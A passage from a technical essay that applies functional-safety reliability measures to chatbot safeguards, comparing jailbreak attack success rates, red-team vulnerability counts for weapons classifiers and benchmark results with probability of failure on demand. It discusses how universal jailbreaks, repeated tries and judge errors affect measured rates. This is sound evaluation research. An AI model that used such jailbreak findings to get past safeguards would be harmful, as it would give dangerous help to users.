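Multiplying PFD by a high demand rate exaggerates the danger from failing hardware, and *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* notes that using PFD there can lead to over-engineering. The Henley–Kumamoto equation, which Analog Devices quotes, gives a better hazard rate for hardware:

hazard rate = PFH × (1 − e^(−d × τ ÷ 2))

As before, d is the demand rate and τ is the interval between proof tests. The part in brackets is roughly the chance that a demand arrives before a test finds a hidden fault. When demands are rare, the hazard rate is nearly equal to the demand rate times the PFD. When they are frequent, the part in brackets approaches 1 and the hazard rate levels off at the PFH.

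The next table applies the equation to the flare function, which has 4.1 dangerous failures per million hours and a proof test every 2,439 hours. The last column is for a classifier that never stops running but fails on one harmful request in 200. Both have a PFD of 0.005.

| Demands per year | Flare function: hazardous events per year | Classifier: harmful responses per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
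| 20 | 0.034 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.036 | 5 |
| 365,000 | 0.036 | 1,825 |

The flare function's figures level off because the plant repairs the valve once a demand exposes a fault. The classifier has no broken part to repair, so it is unchanged after a jailbreak gets through, and the same jailbreak may work again a minute later.

Analog Devices' *Hardware Reliability Metrics* presents both PFD and PFH as targets for random hardware failures. For software, Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calculates PFD from the demands themselves. In the simplest case, where the program always responds to a given demand in the same way,

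PFD = the sum, over all possible demands, of the probability of each demand × (1 if the function fails on it, 0 if not)

The hourly failure rate is this PFD times the number of demands an hour, so it rises with traffic if the mix of demands stays the same. A developer can still set the same PFH target for any level of demand, but the PFH that the safeguards achieve will depend on demand. This is why the same safeguards reach SIL 1 at the small companies in the earlier example but not on the large service. A manufacturer can print a valve's failure rate on its data sheet, but a classifier has no comparable hourly figure until someone specifies the traffic.

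Outages don't follow the hardware equation either, because a failure on demand does not reveal them. In *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, Hokstad derives an approximation for PFD that assumes each demand also tests the function. That is reasonable for a valve, since operators notice when the drum stays shut. But a user who has just received harmful help has no reason to report it. In the billion-exchange example, if a classifier stopped silently and the developer checked it once a day, it would be off for 12 hours on average and miss about 500 harmful requests. The whole outage would count as one dangerous failure in the PFH.

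PFD is therefore a better measure than PFH for the share of demands that defeat a working safeguard, even at very high demand. exida's entry calls failure probability "not meaningful" in continuous mode on the grounds that a broken function soon meets a demand. But a jailbreak can succeed when the safeguard isn't broken, so its probability of success on each demand is meaningful at any traffic level.

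Designers of fire and gas detection systems separate these two kinds of failure. A working detector may miss a leak because the detector is in the wrong place, and a working fire-fighting system may act too late. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* describes methods that use PFD only for the chance that equipment is unavailable, with separate figures for how well the available equipment covers the hazard and deals with it. A chatbot developer could do the same by reporting outages as unavailability and jailbreak success as ineffectiveness.

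### From spam to mass casualties

The SIL bands do not account for the severity of harm. Engineers consider severity earlier, when they decide how often they could tolerate the hazardous event. IEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2022), a technical report for machines and process plants, makes the tolerable risk limit depend on severity and gives examples where the maximum PFH differs between severity levels. So in principle the scheme can handle both spam and weapons requests, if each has its own target.

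The bands cover only a small part of the range a chatbot needs. The demand rates and tolerable rates below are invented to illustrate this.

| Harm | Demands per year | Tolerable successes per year | Required PFD | Tolerable rate in the PFH column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10 million requests | 1 million | 0.1 | 11 million times the SIL 1 ceiling |
| Fraud | 4 million requests | 4,000 | 0.001 | 46,000 times the SIL 1 ceiling |
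| Mass-casualty weapon | 50 campaigns | 0.0001 | 0.000002 | SIL 3 |

For spam, even SIL 1 is far too strict by the PFH column, since it would allow at most one successful request in about eleven years. For the weapon, the PFH column gives an ordinary SIL 3 target, but the required PFD is a fifth of the lowest that the standard permits for one system, so the developer would need several independent layers of safeguards.

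The hazard rate also stops at the harmful response, while the tolerable rate for a weapon probably refers to deaths. The FAA's fleet-risk formula includes the missing steps:

fleet risk = expected number of occurrences × probability that an occurrence leads to an unsafe outcome × severity

If the tolerable rate of attacks were 0.0001 a year and only one successful campaign in a thousand led to an attack, the required PFD in the last row would rise from 0.000002 to 0.002. The fraction of successful campaigns that lead to an attack can thus change the required PFD by three SIL levels, and there is very little evidence for estimating it.

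*SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* offers two ways to handle a range of consequences. An analyst can divide them into segments and set a tolerable frequency for each, or weight each segment by severity and set one limit for the total. Suppose a mass-casualty attack counts as much as a billion successful spam requests. With the figures in the table, a developer who cut spam by 10% could then let attacks become twice as frequent without raising the total. Separate limits would prevent that exchange, so they are the safer choice for a chatbot.

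## Is a jailbreak success rate a probability of failure on demand?

The calculations so far have mostly used invented values for the chance that a harmful request gets past a working safeguard. The obvious source of real values is a jailbreak test, in which testers try to get harmful help from a model. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals or attempts that succeeded. Like a PFD, it is the number of safeguard failures divided by the number of tries.

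A PFD is an average over the demand profile, whereas a jailbreak success rate is an average over inputs that the testers chose. Suppose a safeguard stops every plainly worded harmful request but only half of those that come with a jailbreak. A test of only jailbreaks will give a success rate of 50%. If 2% of the harmful requests in real traffic come with a jailbreak, the PFD is 1%.

### Three parts of a threat model

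In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, and argue that researchers must define that probability before estimating it. Their definition, which they call a threat model, has three parts. The success criterion determines which responses count as harmful. The goal distribution gives the probability of each harmful goal. The attack conditions cover what the attackers know, what they may do and what resources they have.

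Each part corresponds to something in the definition of PFD:

| Part of the threat model | Counterpart in a PFD | Usual choice in a jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | The definition of a dangerous failure | A judge, often another AI model, labels each response |
| Goal distribution | What the demands ask for | A fixed list of harmful prompts with equal weights |
| Attack conditions | How the demands arrive, including their wording, the sender's skill and the number of tries | A few attack methods that the testers picked |

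The goal distribution and the attack conditions together make up the demand profile. Engineers hardly need the last row for the flare valve, because one pressure rise is much like another, but for a chatbot that row may matter more than the other two.

An attack success rate would equal the PFD of a working safeguard if the testers' goals and attacks matched those of real users and the judge made no mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case that comes close, in which the goals are the harmful prompts that people send to a deployed system. A difference in success rate between two categories of harm then shows which kind of request the system complies with more often in real use. With an ordinary test list, the difference may show only that one category has easier prompts.

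### One try or 392

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an attack success rate is usually the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed. Many studies count a goal as achieved if any one of several attempts succeeds. A prompt that works 1% of the time is therefore almost certain to be counted as a success if it gets 392 independent attempts, since the earlier formula for at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, gives 0.98 when p is 0.01 and K is 392.

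The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older open model from Meta. One method scored 89%, but for that score the researchers collected 392 responses to each prompt and let an automated scorer pick the most promising one. The other method scored 31% with one response per prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the two percentages do not show which method works better.

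They also tested repetition without any jailbreak, sending 160 plain requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that made its responses unusually random. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of the same model, plain requests sent once had succeeded 31% of the time, and the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% with about 50 tries. The comparison is rough because the two studies' judges were not identical, but much of that method's apparent strength may have come from the number of tries.

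The right value of K for a PFD depends on what counts as one demand. K is 1 if a demand is a single prompt, but if a demand is a whole campaign, K should be the number of tries that real actors make. Over a campaign of 60 prompts, the length used in the earlier example, a 1% chance of success per prompt becomes a 45% chance of at least one success.

An analyst usually can't convert a published rate from one K to another because, as with campaigns, the result depends on how much the successes cluster on particular prompts. If an average of 1% means that one prompt in a hundred always works and the rest never do, the rate stays at 1% however many times the testers try each prompt.

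A success rate of 0% can be just as ambiguous. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 100 harmful requests. When the models always chose the most probable next word, none of them complied with any request. The researchers then used each model's word probabilities to estimate the chance that a response would turn harmful if the model chose its words partly at random, as most chatbots do. The estimate was 0.4% for two of the models and 21% for a third. All three had a success rate of 0% in the test, but the third model's PFD on these requests would be much higher.

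At the other extreme, Kapoor and colleagues tried 18 known jailbreaks on the same requests and sampled 100 responses to each combination. Three of the four models gave at least one harmful response to every request, a success rate of 100%, so with enough tries the rate no longer distinguishes between models.

The choice of settings for an attack method has a similar effect. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested one attack with 36 settings on 100 harmful prompts. The table gives three success rates calculated from the same responses, and the attacker behaviour for which each would be the right average for a PFD.

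| Success rate | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Attackers' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 36 settings | 16% | 3% | They pick a setting at random and try once |
| Best setting | 81% | 17% | They all know the best setting and use only that one |
| At least one setting works | 100% | 43% | They all try all 36 |

Researchers who introduce a new attack often report results only for its best setting. Maple and colleagues want them to report all three figures, which would let readers see how far the best figure is from a typical one. Calculating a probability of failure on demand would still require data on how many real attackers use this method.

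### "Harmful" prompts that break no rule

A jailbreak test may wrongly count an answer to a harmless question as a safeguard failure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 prompts from the study of 17 jailbreak methods, which were written to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. The prompts in the adult content category include requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites charge subscriptions. Answering these would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading.

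The political activities category had success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models, although OpenAI's policy prohibited such activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the category's ten prompts with the policy that was probably in force at the time. One prompt clearly called for a response that would have broken the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Several asked only whether the model could do something prohibited.

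A few harmless prompts can account for most of a low reported failure rate. Suppose a test has 100 prompts, of which 20 are harmless, and the model answers all 20 of those and 2 of the other 80. The reported jailbreak success rate is 22%, but the model failed on only 2.5% of the real demands. The reported rate can also be too low if the test leaves out requests that people make in practice and that the safeguard handles badly.

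### Errors by the judge

Even with the right prompts, somebody or something has to decide which responses are harmful. The formula for a classifier's flag rate applies again, with responses in place of requests. If a is the true probability that an attack succeeds, TPR (the true-positive rate) is the judge's sensitivity and FPR is its false-positive rate, then on average

expected success rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

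Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally safe, with a true success probability of 0.5, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. The systems nevertheless score 0.46 and 0.60, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on them. The following error rates reproduce the example:

| System | TPR | FPR | Calculation | Expected success rate |
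|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 | 0.60 |

One study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite scored the same jailbreak with two judges. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, so the choice of judge determined which model looked safer.

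For a safeguard that rarely fails, false positives are the main problem. Suppose the true PFD is 0.001 and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. The expected success rate is 0.0109, almost eleven times too high, so a safeguard in the SIL 2 band appears to be in the SIL 1 band. As the true PFD approaches zero, the expected rate approaches the FPR, so an uncorrected test cannot show a PFD below the judge's FPR. Testers can remove most of this error by having people read every flagged response, which is manageable when flags are rare.

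### Thirteen jailbreaks in 695,000 queries

Red-team results for Anthropic's weapons classifiers show how much a success rate can differ from a PFD. Cunningham and colleagues tested four successive systems by paying outsiders to look for jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated grader scored each answer against a list of criteria. An answer passed if its score was at least half that of an answer from a model without safeguards. A jailbreak that got passing answers to more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

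On the oldest system, participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, or about 0.000019 per query. As a PFD, that rate would fall in SIL 4, the strictest band. Four of the 13 jailbreaks got passing answers to all eight questions, and participants estimated that these four took an average of 27 hours to find. For someone who has one of these four, the PFD on such questions is close to 1.

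Both readings come from the same data because the figure of 0.000019 is the number of jailbreaks divided by the number of queries, and most of the queries were steps in the search for a jailbreak. A thief who opens a combination lock on the 50,000th try has a success rate of 0.00002 per try, but can open it every time from then on. The red-team figure measures how much searching it takes to find a jailbreak. It gives almost no information about how often the jailbreak works afterwards, since participants had little reason to keep using one after submitting it.

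Counting answers instead of jailbreaks changes the band. Four jailbreaks had eight passing answers each and nine had at least six each, for a total of at least 86 harmful answers. That is 0.00012 per query, which is in the SIL 3 band. The count still leaves out any answers from jailbreaks that worked on five questions or fewer.

What people do with a jailbreak after finding it has a much larger effect. Participants sent about 174,000 queries for each jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. If someone finds such a jailbreak after that many failures and then uses it successfully on 60 questions, about 0.03% of their queries have succeeded. If they instead share it with 1,000 people who each use it successfully on 60 questions, about 26% of the whole group's queries have succeeded. The safeguard is equally strong in both cases, and the rates differ because the demand profile has changed.

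The number of queries is not quite the number of demands either. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the programme for other purposes, but the remaining users could still have sent many harmless queries. The researchers call their figure a vulnerability discovery rate, not a PFD, and use it to compare systems that received different amounts of testing.

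Their results for all four systems follow. The exchange classifier reads each response together with its prompt. The two-stage system saves computing power by sending only suspicious exchanges to its stronger classifier. The production system also uses a probe, which reads the model's internal activity.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per query | Jailbreaks that passed on all eight questions | Reported time to find |
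|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 695,000 | 13 | 0.000019 | 4 | 27 hours on average, for those four |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0000089 | 1 | 100 hours, for that one |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0000088 | 0 | 33 hours on average, for all five |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0000051 | 0 | 30 hours |

If the last three rates were PFDs, they would all be below the lowest target that IEC 61508 allows. The safeguards probably improved. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts on the production system, participants found only one high-risk vulnerability, and it did not work on all eight questions. But the counts are small, and the attack conditions also changed. For the two newest systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their grading criteria, and shifted the rewards towards jailbreaks that worked on every question.

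The zero result for the two-stage system also depends on who attacked it. Experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The classifier was the same, so the difference comes from the attackers. A PFD would have to weight the two groups by how often people like them make real demands.

The same research includes a test that looks more like a PFD measurement. Cunningham and colleagues replayed about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to get weapons information, and counted the harmful answers that each classifier missed. The success rate against their best probe was about 1.4%, nearly 3,000 times the production system's rate per query. However, the probe was only one component of such a system. The rates also differ in what they include, since the replay rate covers every harmful answer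 that gets through, while the live rate covers only jailbreaks that work on at least six questions. The red-teamers had also been attacking other systems, so they could not adapt to the probe.

An answer that the grader counts as a successful attack may be less dangerous than it looks, because some jailbreaks make the model less capable. Two jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues examined cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. The grader checks whether an answer has enough of the expected detail to be harmful, so an attack can count as successful without producing usable instructions.

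### How a current benchmark defines its rate

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has tried to standardise the measurement. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, define the attack success rate as

violating responses to attack prompts ÷ all evaluated responses to attack prompts

Each prompt is a separate interaction with one response and no follow-up, so the unit is a single prompt rather than the best of many tries. The testers sent 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, to eight open-weight models. They sent each request once in plain form and again with attacks applied, and analysed the results for 11 attacks. The models gave violating responses to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the attack prompts.

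The 18.65% could be a PFD only if it reflected how often real users send each kind of prompt. The benchmark gives every category of harm the same number of requests, although their frequencies in real traffic differ greatly. The figure also depends on which attacks were tested, because average success rates ranged from 12.0% for the least effective type to 35.7% for the most effective. For each attack, the testers also chose the settings that had worked best on a set of practice prompts.

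They also selected the requests partly by outcome. From about 12,000 candidates, they kept only those that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two of 12 models, then favoured those that most of the models had handled safely. This is a sensible way to find requests that are truly harmful and that safeguards usually stop, but it guarantees a failure rate of at least one in six across the 12 screening models, however rarely those models fail on real requests.

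The benchmark's success criterion covers more than dangerous failures in this context. In most categories, a response is violating if it gives actionable help or if it treats the harmful act as acceptable. A response that praises a crime without explaining how to commit it therefore counts as violating, even though it gives the user no harmful help.

The published error rates for the automated judge also can't be used to correct the reported success rate of 18.65%. On a set of 859 responses that people had labelled, the judge missed 16.4% of the violating responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the acceptable ones. With these error rates, the formula gives a success rate of at least 37.9%, even for models that never fail. The reported rate is about half of that, and solving for the true success probability gives −42%. The error rates from the labelled set therefore can't apply to the benchmark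 as a whole, possibly because the benchmark produced more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. MLCommons warns against treating the absolute rates as precise, and grades each model relative to a reference model.

Even so, measuring plain requests and attacks separately is useful. If j is the share of real demands that come with a jailbreak, then

PFD = (1 − j) × success rate on plain requests + j × success rate on attack prompts

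For indiscriminate weapons, the benchmark gives failure rates of 3.65% for plain requests and 17.85% for requests with a jailbreak. If we ignore the judge's errors and assume that both sets of prompts resemble real ones, the PFD would be about 5.1% if one demand in ten comes with a jailbreak, and 10.8% if half do. Three of the eight models had a lower overall failure rate under attack than for plain requests, so a larger share of jailbreaks would reduce their PFD. MLCommons cannot yet say whether those models recognised the attacks, misunderstood them or gave responses that the judge misread.

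### What a test would need

Functional safety has rules for estimating a PFD from test results. In an annex on software that already exists, IEC (2000) lists the conditions for a simple statistical test of a low-demand function. The test inputs must have the same distribution as the demands in operation, the tests must be independent with respect to the cause of failure, and there must be an adequate way to detect any failure. The annex also requires more than 100 tests and no failures. These last two requirements are specific to the annex's formula, but any estimate of a PFD from tests needs some version of the first three.

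Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, call the annex sparse and sometimes misleading. They insist that the inputs must have exactly the same distribution as in use, and that failure detection must be perfect, with no false alarms. They add that the probability of failure must stay constant. *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a mailing-list discussion of the standard's next edition, suggests that their view of the annex is common. One participant describes almost universal agreement that the annex is not enough, but much disagreement about what to add.

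Their example of why similar inputs are not enough closely resembles a jailbreak. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it no longer performs its normal function. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The operating history that a buyer sees doesn't contain that combination, so the software appears highly reliable. If the buyer's own system occasionally produces it, the software will fail each time. The two sets of inputs differ only in that combination, which causes all the failures. A universal jailbreak missing from the test set would distort a chatbot's estimated PFD in the same way.

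Applied to a chatbot, the conditions look like this:

| Condition | What a jailbreak test would need | What happens now |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as real demands | Goals, wording, skill and number of tries in the proportions found in use | Testers choose all of these |
| Independent tests | Successes that do not share a cause | One jailbreak can account for many successes |
| Reliable detection of failures | A judge whose false-positive rate is far below the target PFD, or people who check its flags | Automated judges make frequent errors |
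| Constant probability of failure | One version of the safeguard, and attackers who do not learn during the test | Red-teamers learn from every refusal |

A test also has to cover the whole safety function. Red-teamers usually attack a safeguard that is switched on, so their results estimate q, the chance that a demand defeats a running safeguard, but not U, the chance that the safeguard isn't running. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure can act as effective jailbreaks. A test that bypasses the real service, for example by running the classifier on stored text, would miss these bugs.

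For common harms, a developer could meet most of these conditions without any attackers. When its staff read the random sample of exchanges to count self-harm requests, they could also count how many of those requests received harmful help. If two of the roughly 50 requests in 100,000 exchanges received such help, the estimated PFD per prompt would be 4%. The estimate would be rough, but it would average over real demands, and it would include outages because it uses the responses people received.

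Weapons requests are too rare for this method, so a developer has to rely on red-team tests. Each result is a probability of failure for one kind of attacker, and the PFD is the average of these probabilities, weighted by each kind's share of the demands. Suppose the safeguards fail on 0.1% of campaigns by people without a jailbreak and on every campaign by people with a universal one. If one campaign in 50 has a universal jailbreak, the PFD is about 0.021. If one in 500 does, the PFD is about 0.003. The PFD therefore depends heavily on the share of campaigns with a working jailbreak, which a red-team test does not measure.

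## How many tests would show that a safeguard meets a target?

Even a developer that can draw harmful requests from real use in the right proportions and judge every response correctly has to decide how many requests to send. A safeguard that stops 100 out of 100 may be excellent, but one that fails on average on one demand in fifty would get the same result 13% of the time.

### Counting demands without a failure

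If the PFD is p, the chance of stopping one demand is 1 − p, and the chance of stopping n independent demands in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the PFD is below p, the developer needs a test that a safeguard with a PFD of p would pass at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. The number of failure-free demands is therefore

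n ≈ 3 ÷ PFD at 95% confidence, or 4.6 ÷ PFD at 99%

| Target | PFD | Demands at 95% | Demands at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit of SIL 1 | 0.1 | 30 | 46 |
| Upper limit of SIL 2 | 0.01 | 300 | 460 |
| Upper limit of SIL 3 | 0.001 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| Upper limit of SIL 4 | 0.0001 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| Lowest target IEC 61508 allows | 0.00001 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| SIL 1 by the PFH column, at a billion exchanges a day | 0.00000024 | 12.5 million | 19 million |

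The chatbot in the last row received 1,000 harmful requests a day, so 12.5 million would take 34 years to arrive. The mass-casualty weapon example required a PFD of 0.000002 per campaign. Showing that a safeguard met this target would require 1.5 million campaigns without a failure, which would take 30,000 years at 50 campaigns a year.

The test can also reject safeguards that meet the target. A safeguard with a PFD ten times lower than the target still has a 26% chance of failing the test, and to pass 95% of the time, its PFD has to be nearly 60 times lower than the target. A developer can instead plan a longer test that allows some failures. At 95% confidence, the test needs about 4.7 ÷ target PFD demands if it allows one failure, and 6.3 ÷ target PFD if it allows two.

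### What happens if the tests are not independent

The formula makes the usual assumptions for estimating a PFD from tests: the demands are independent and drawn from the real demand profile, the judge makes no errors, and the system does not change.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine the assumption of independence. They use a model in which a failure makes another failure on the next demand more or less likely. If λ is the probability that one failure follows another, the chance of seeing no failures in n demands is

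(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ) × p ÷ (1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹

If demands are independent, λ equals p and the expression reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to a safeguard with a PFD of exactly 0.001, which should pass a test of 3,000 demands only 5% of the time.

| Chance that a failure follows a failure | Chance of passing 3,000 demands | Demands needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 5% | 3,000 |
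| 50% | 22% | 6,000 |
| 90% | 74% | 30,000 |

Replaying recorded traffic in its original order could produce this kind of clustering, because someone with a working jailbreak tends to send several requests in a row. Drawing single requests at random from a large pool would mostly avoid it.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that a very long run without failures can eventually lower a cautious assessor's confidence in the system if the assessor doubts that the tests are independent. Even a good system with a small, independent chance of failure on each test should fail sooner or later. If it never does, the assessor may start to suspect that the tests are all repeating one result.

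### The limits of testing

The classic account of how little testing can prove comes from Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They were writing about requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for equipment in airliners. They asked what someone with no prior opinion of a program should believe after watching it run for a time t₀ without failing. Their answer was

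chance of running for a further time t without failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. An observer must therefore see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, before giving even odds to a billion more. Similarly, after 3,000 failure-free demands, an observer who began by treating every PFD as equally likely should give only a 50% chance to another 3,000 without a failure. This is compatible with 95% confidence that the PFD is below 0.001, because a PFD of 0.0003 would meet that target but would still probably produce a failure in the next 3,000 demands.

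Littlewood and Strigini then looked for other evidence that might fill the gap. A good record of earlier projects adds little. If a development method has succeeded in all of n projects, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which is 91% after nine successes. Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one military-style command and control system, reaching an average of 289 units of running time between failures took 22 times that long in testing, and reaching an average of 1,054 units took 70 times that long. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so earlier tests do not fully count towards the repaired version. The same is true when a developer retrains its classifier after each successful jailbreak.

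They advised designing the surroundings so that nobody needs such reliable software. They cited British nuclear guidelines under which no one could assume a PFD better than 0.0001 for safety-critical software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at SIL 4, but another recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

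Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit discussed in the 1993 paper depends on the system and on how much testing someone can do. They reject the common reading that it was fixed at 0.0001 or 0.00001. They add that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubts now concerned the test equipment and the means of recognising a failure. The same doubts apply to chatbots. A developer could send 12.5 million prompts by machine, but it would struggle to find 12.5 million independent requests that resemble real ones, and to judge the responses accurately enough.

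### Can prior knowledge replace some of the tests?

In a Bayesian analysis, the assessor starts with beliefs about the PFD and updates them after the test. Strong initial beliefs can reduce the number of tests needed, but the assessor risks assuming the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to prevent this. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the method then finds the least favourable conclusion compatible with those beliefs and the test results.

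*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution for the chance that a system will handle its next m demands without failure. The table applies this solution to two invented assessors who see 3,000 failure-free demands and want to know the chance that the next 1,000 will also be failure-free.

| Belief before the test | Worst-case chance of 1,000 successes, before the test | After the test |
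|---|---|---|
| 90% sure that the PFD is at most 0.001 | 33% | 36% |
| The same, and 50% sure that it is at most 0.00001 | 64% | 92% |

The first assessor gains little from the test. No number of further successes could raise the figure above 37%, because the stated belief allows for a PFD of exactly 0.001, and a safeguard with that PFD has only a 37% chance of handling 1,000 demands without failure. The second assessor gains much more from the same test, but only because of a belief that 3,000 tests could not have established.

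It is hard to justify such a belief about a chatbot's safeguards. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini point out that good engineering practice is evidence that software may have no faults, not that its PFD is below a particular number. That evidence can help with a short program in a nuclear plant, but it helps much less with a classifier that almost certainly has faults.

### Extrapolating from near misses

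Another way to reduce the number of tests is to learn more from each one. A single response shows only whether the safeguard failed. If the model chooses its words partly at random, a tester can also estimate the probability that a response to the same query shows the unwanted behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the query's elicitation probability. If a model's only safeguard is its own refusals, its PFD is the average elicitation probability over the demand profile.

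The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, wanted to predict the highest elicitation probability in a large deployment from a small test. Their method has six steps:

1. Draw a test set of queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability p, either by sampling many responses or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful answer.
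3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
4. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate the share S of queries that score at least as high as each. In a test of 1,000, S is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth.
5. Fit a straight line to these ten points, ln S = aψ + b.
6. For a deployment of n queries, set S to 1 ÷ n and solve for the score, ψ = −(ln n + b) ÷ a. Converting this score back to a probability gives the forecast.

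The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. The method assumes the Gumbel pattern, for which the points in step 5 lie close to a line.

Suppose that the tenth-highest elicitation probability in a test of 1,000 queries is 0.0001, the highest is 0.001, and the points between them lie on the line. Each tenfold increase in queries then reduces −ln p by a quarter:

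| Number of queries | −ln p | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | Test |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.001 | Test |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.006 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 0.02 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 0.05 | Forecast |

A tester who took one response to each of the 1,000 queries would probably have seen no failures. Among a million queries, the most effective one is forecast to cause a failure about one time in twenty.

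To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared each forecast with the true value. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the test results. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

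The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The researchers mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model can give the same help in many different words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled complete responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term, and the average error fell to a factor of about 1.5.

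The experiments used Claude models from 2024 and always drew test and deployment queries from the same source, so they did not examine any shift between the two. Jones and colleagues note that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model. The method therefore accounts for the size of a deployment, but not for differences between the test set and real demands.

### Newer methods

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts from WildChat marked as toxic, using the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. According to the paper, the forecast assumes that the points stay close to the line far beyond the test and that the test set includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. The second assumption is a serious problem for jailbreaks.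 If one campaign in 500 uses a universal jailbreak, a test of 100 campaigns has an 82% chance of containing none, and the results for the other campaigns give almost no information about what the jailbreak would do.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. They have tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots.

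Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, improve the estimate of each elicitation probability. They alter a copy of the model to make it less safe, sample responses from the copy, and correct for the alteration. If a harmful response is 100 times as likely to come from the copy as from the original, it counts as one hundredth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, needs ten to twenty times fewer samples than direct testing. It can measure a probability of about 0.0001 with 500 samples, where direct testing would usually find no failures. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial chatbots. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) similarly estimates the probability of individual rare events directly instead of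 extrapolating to them.

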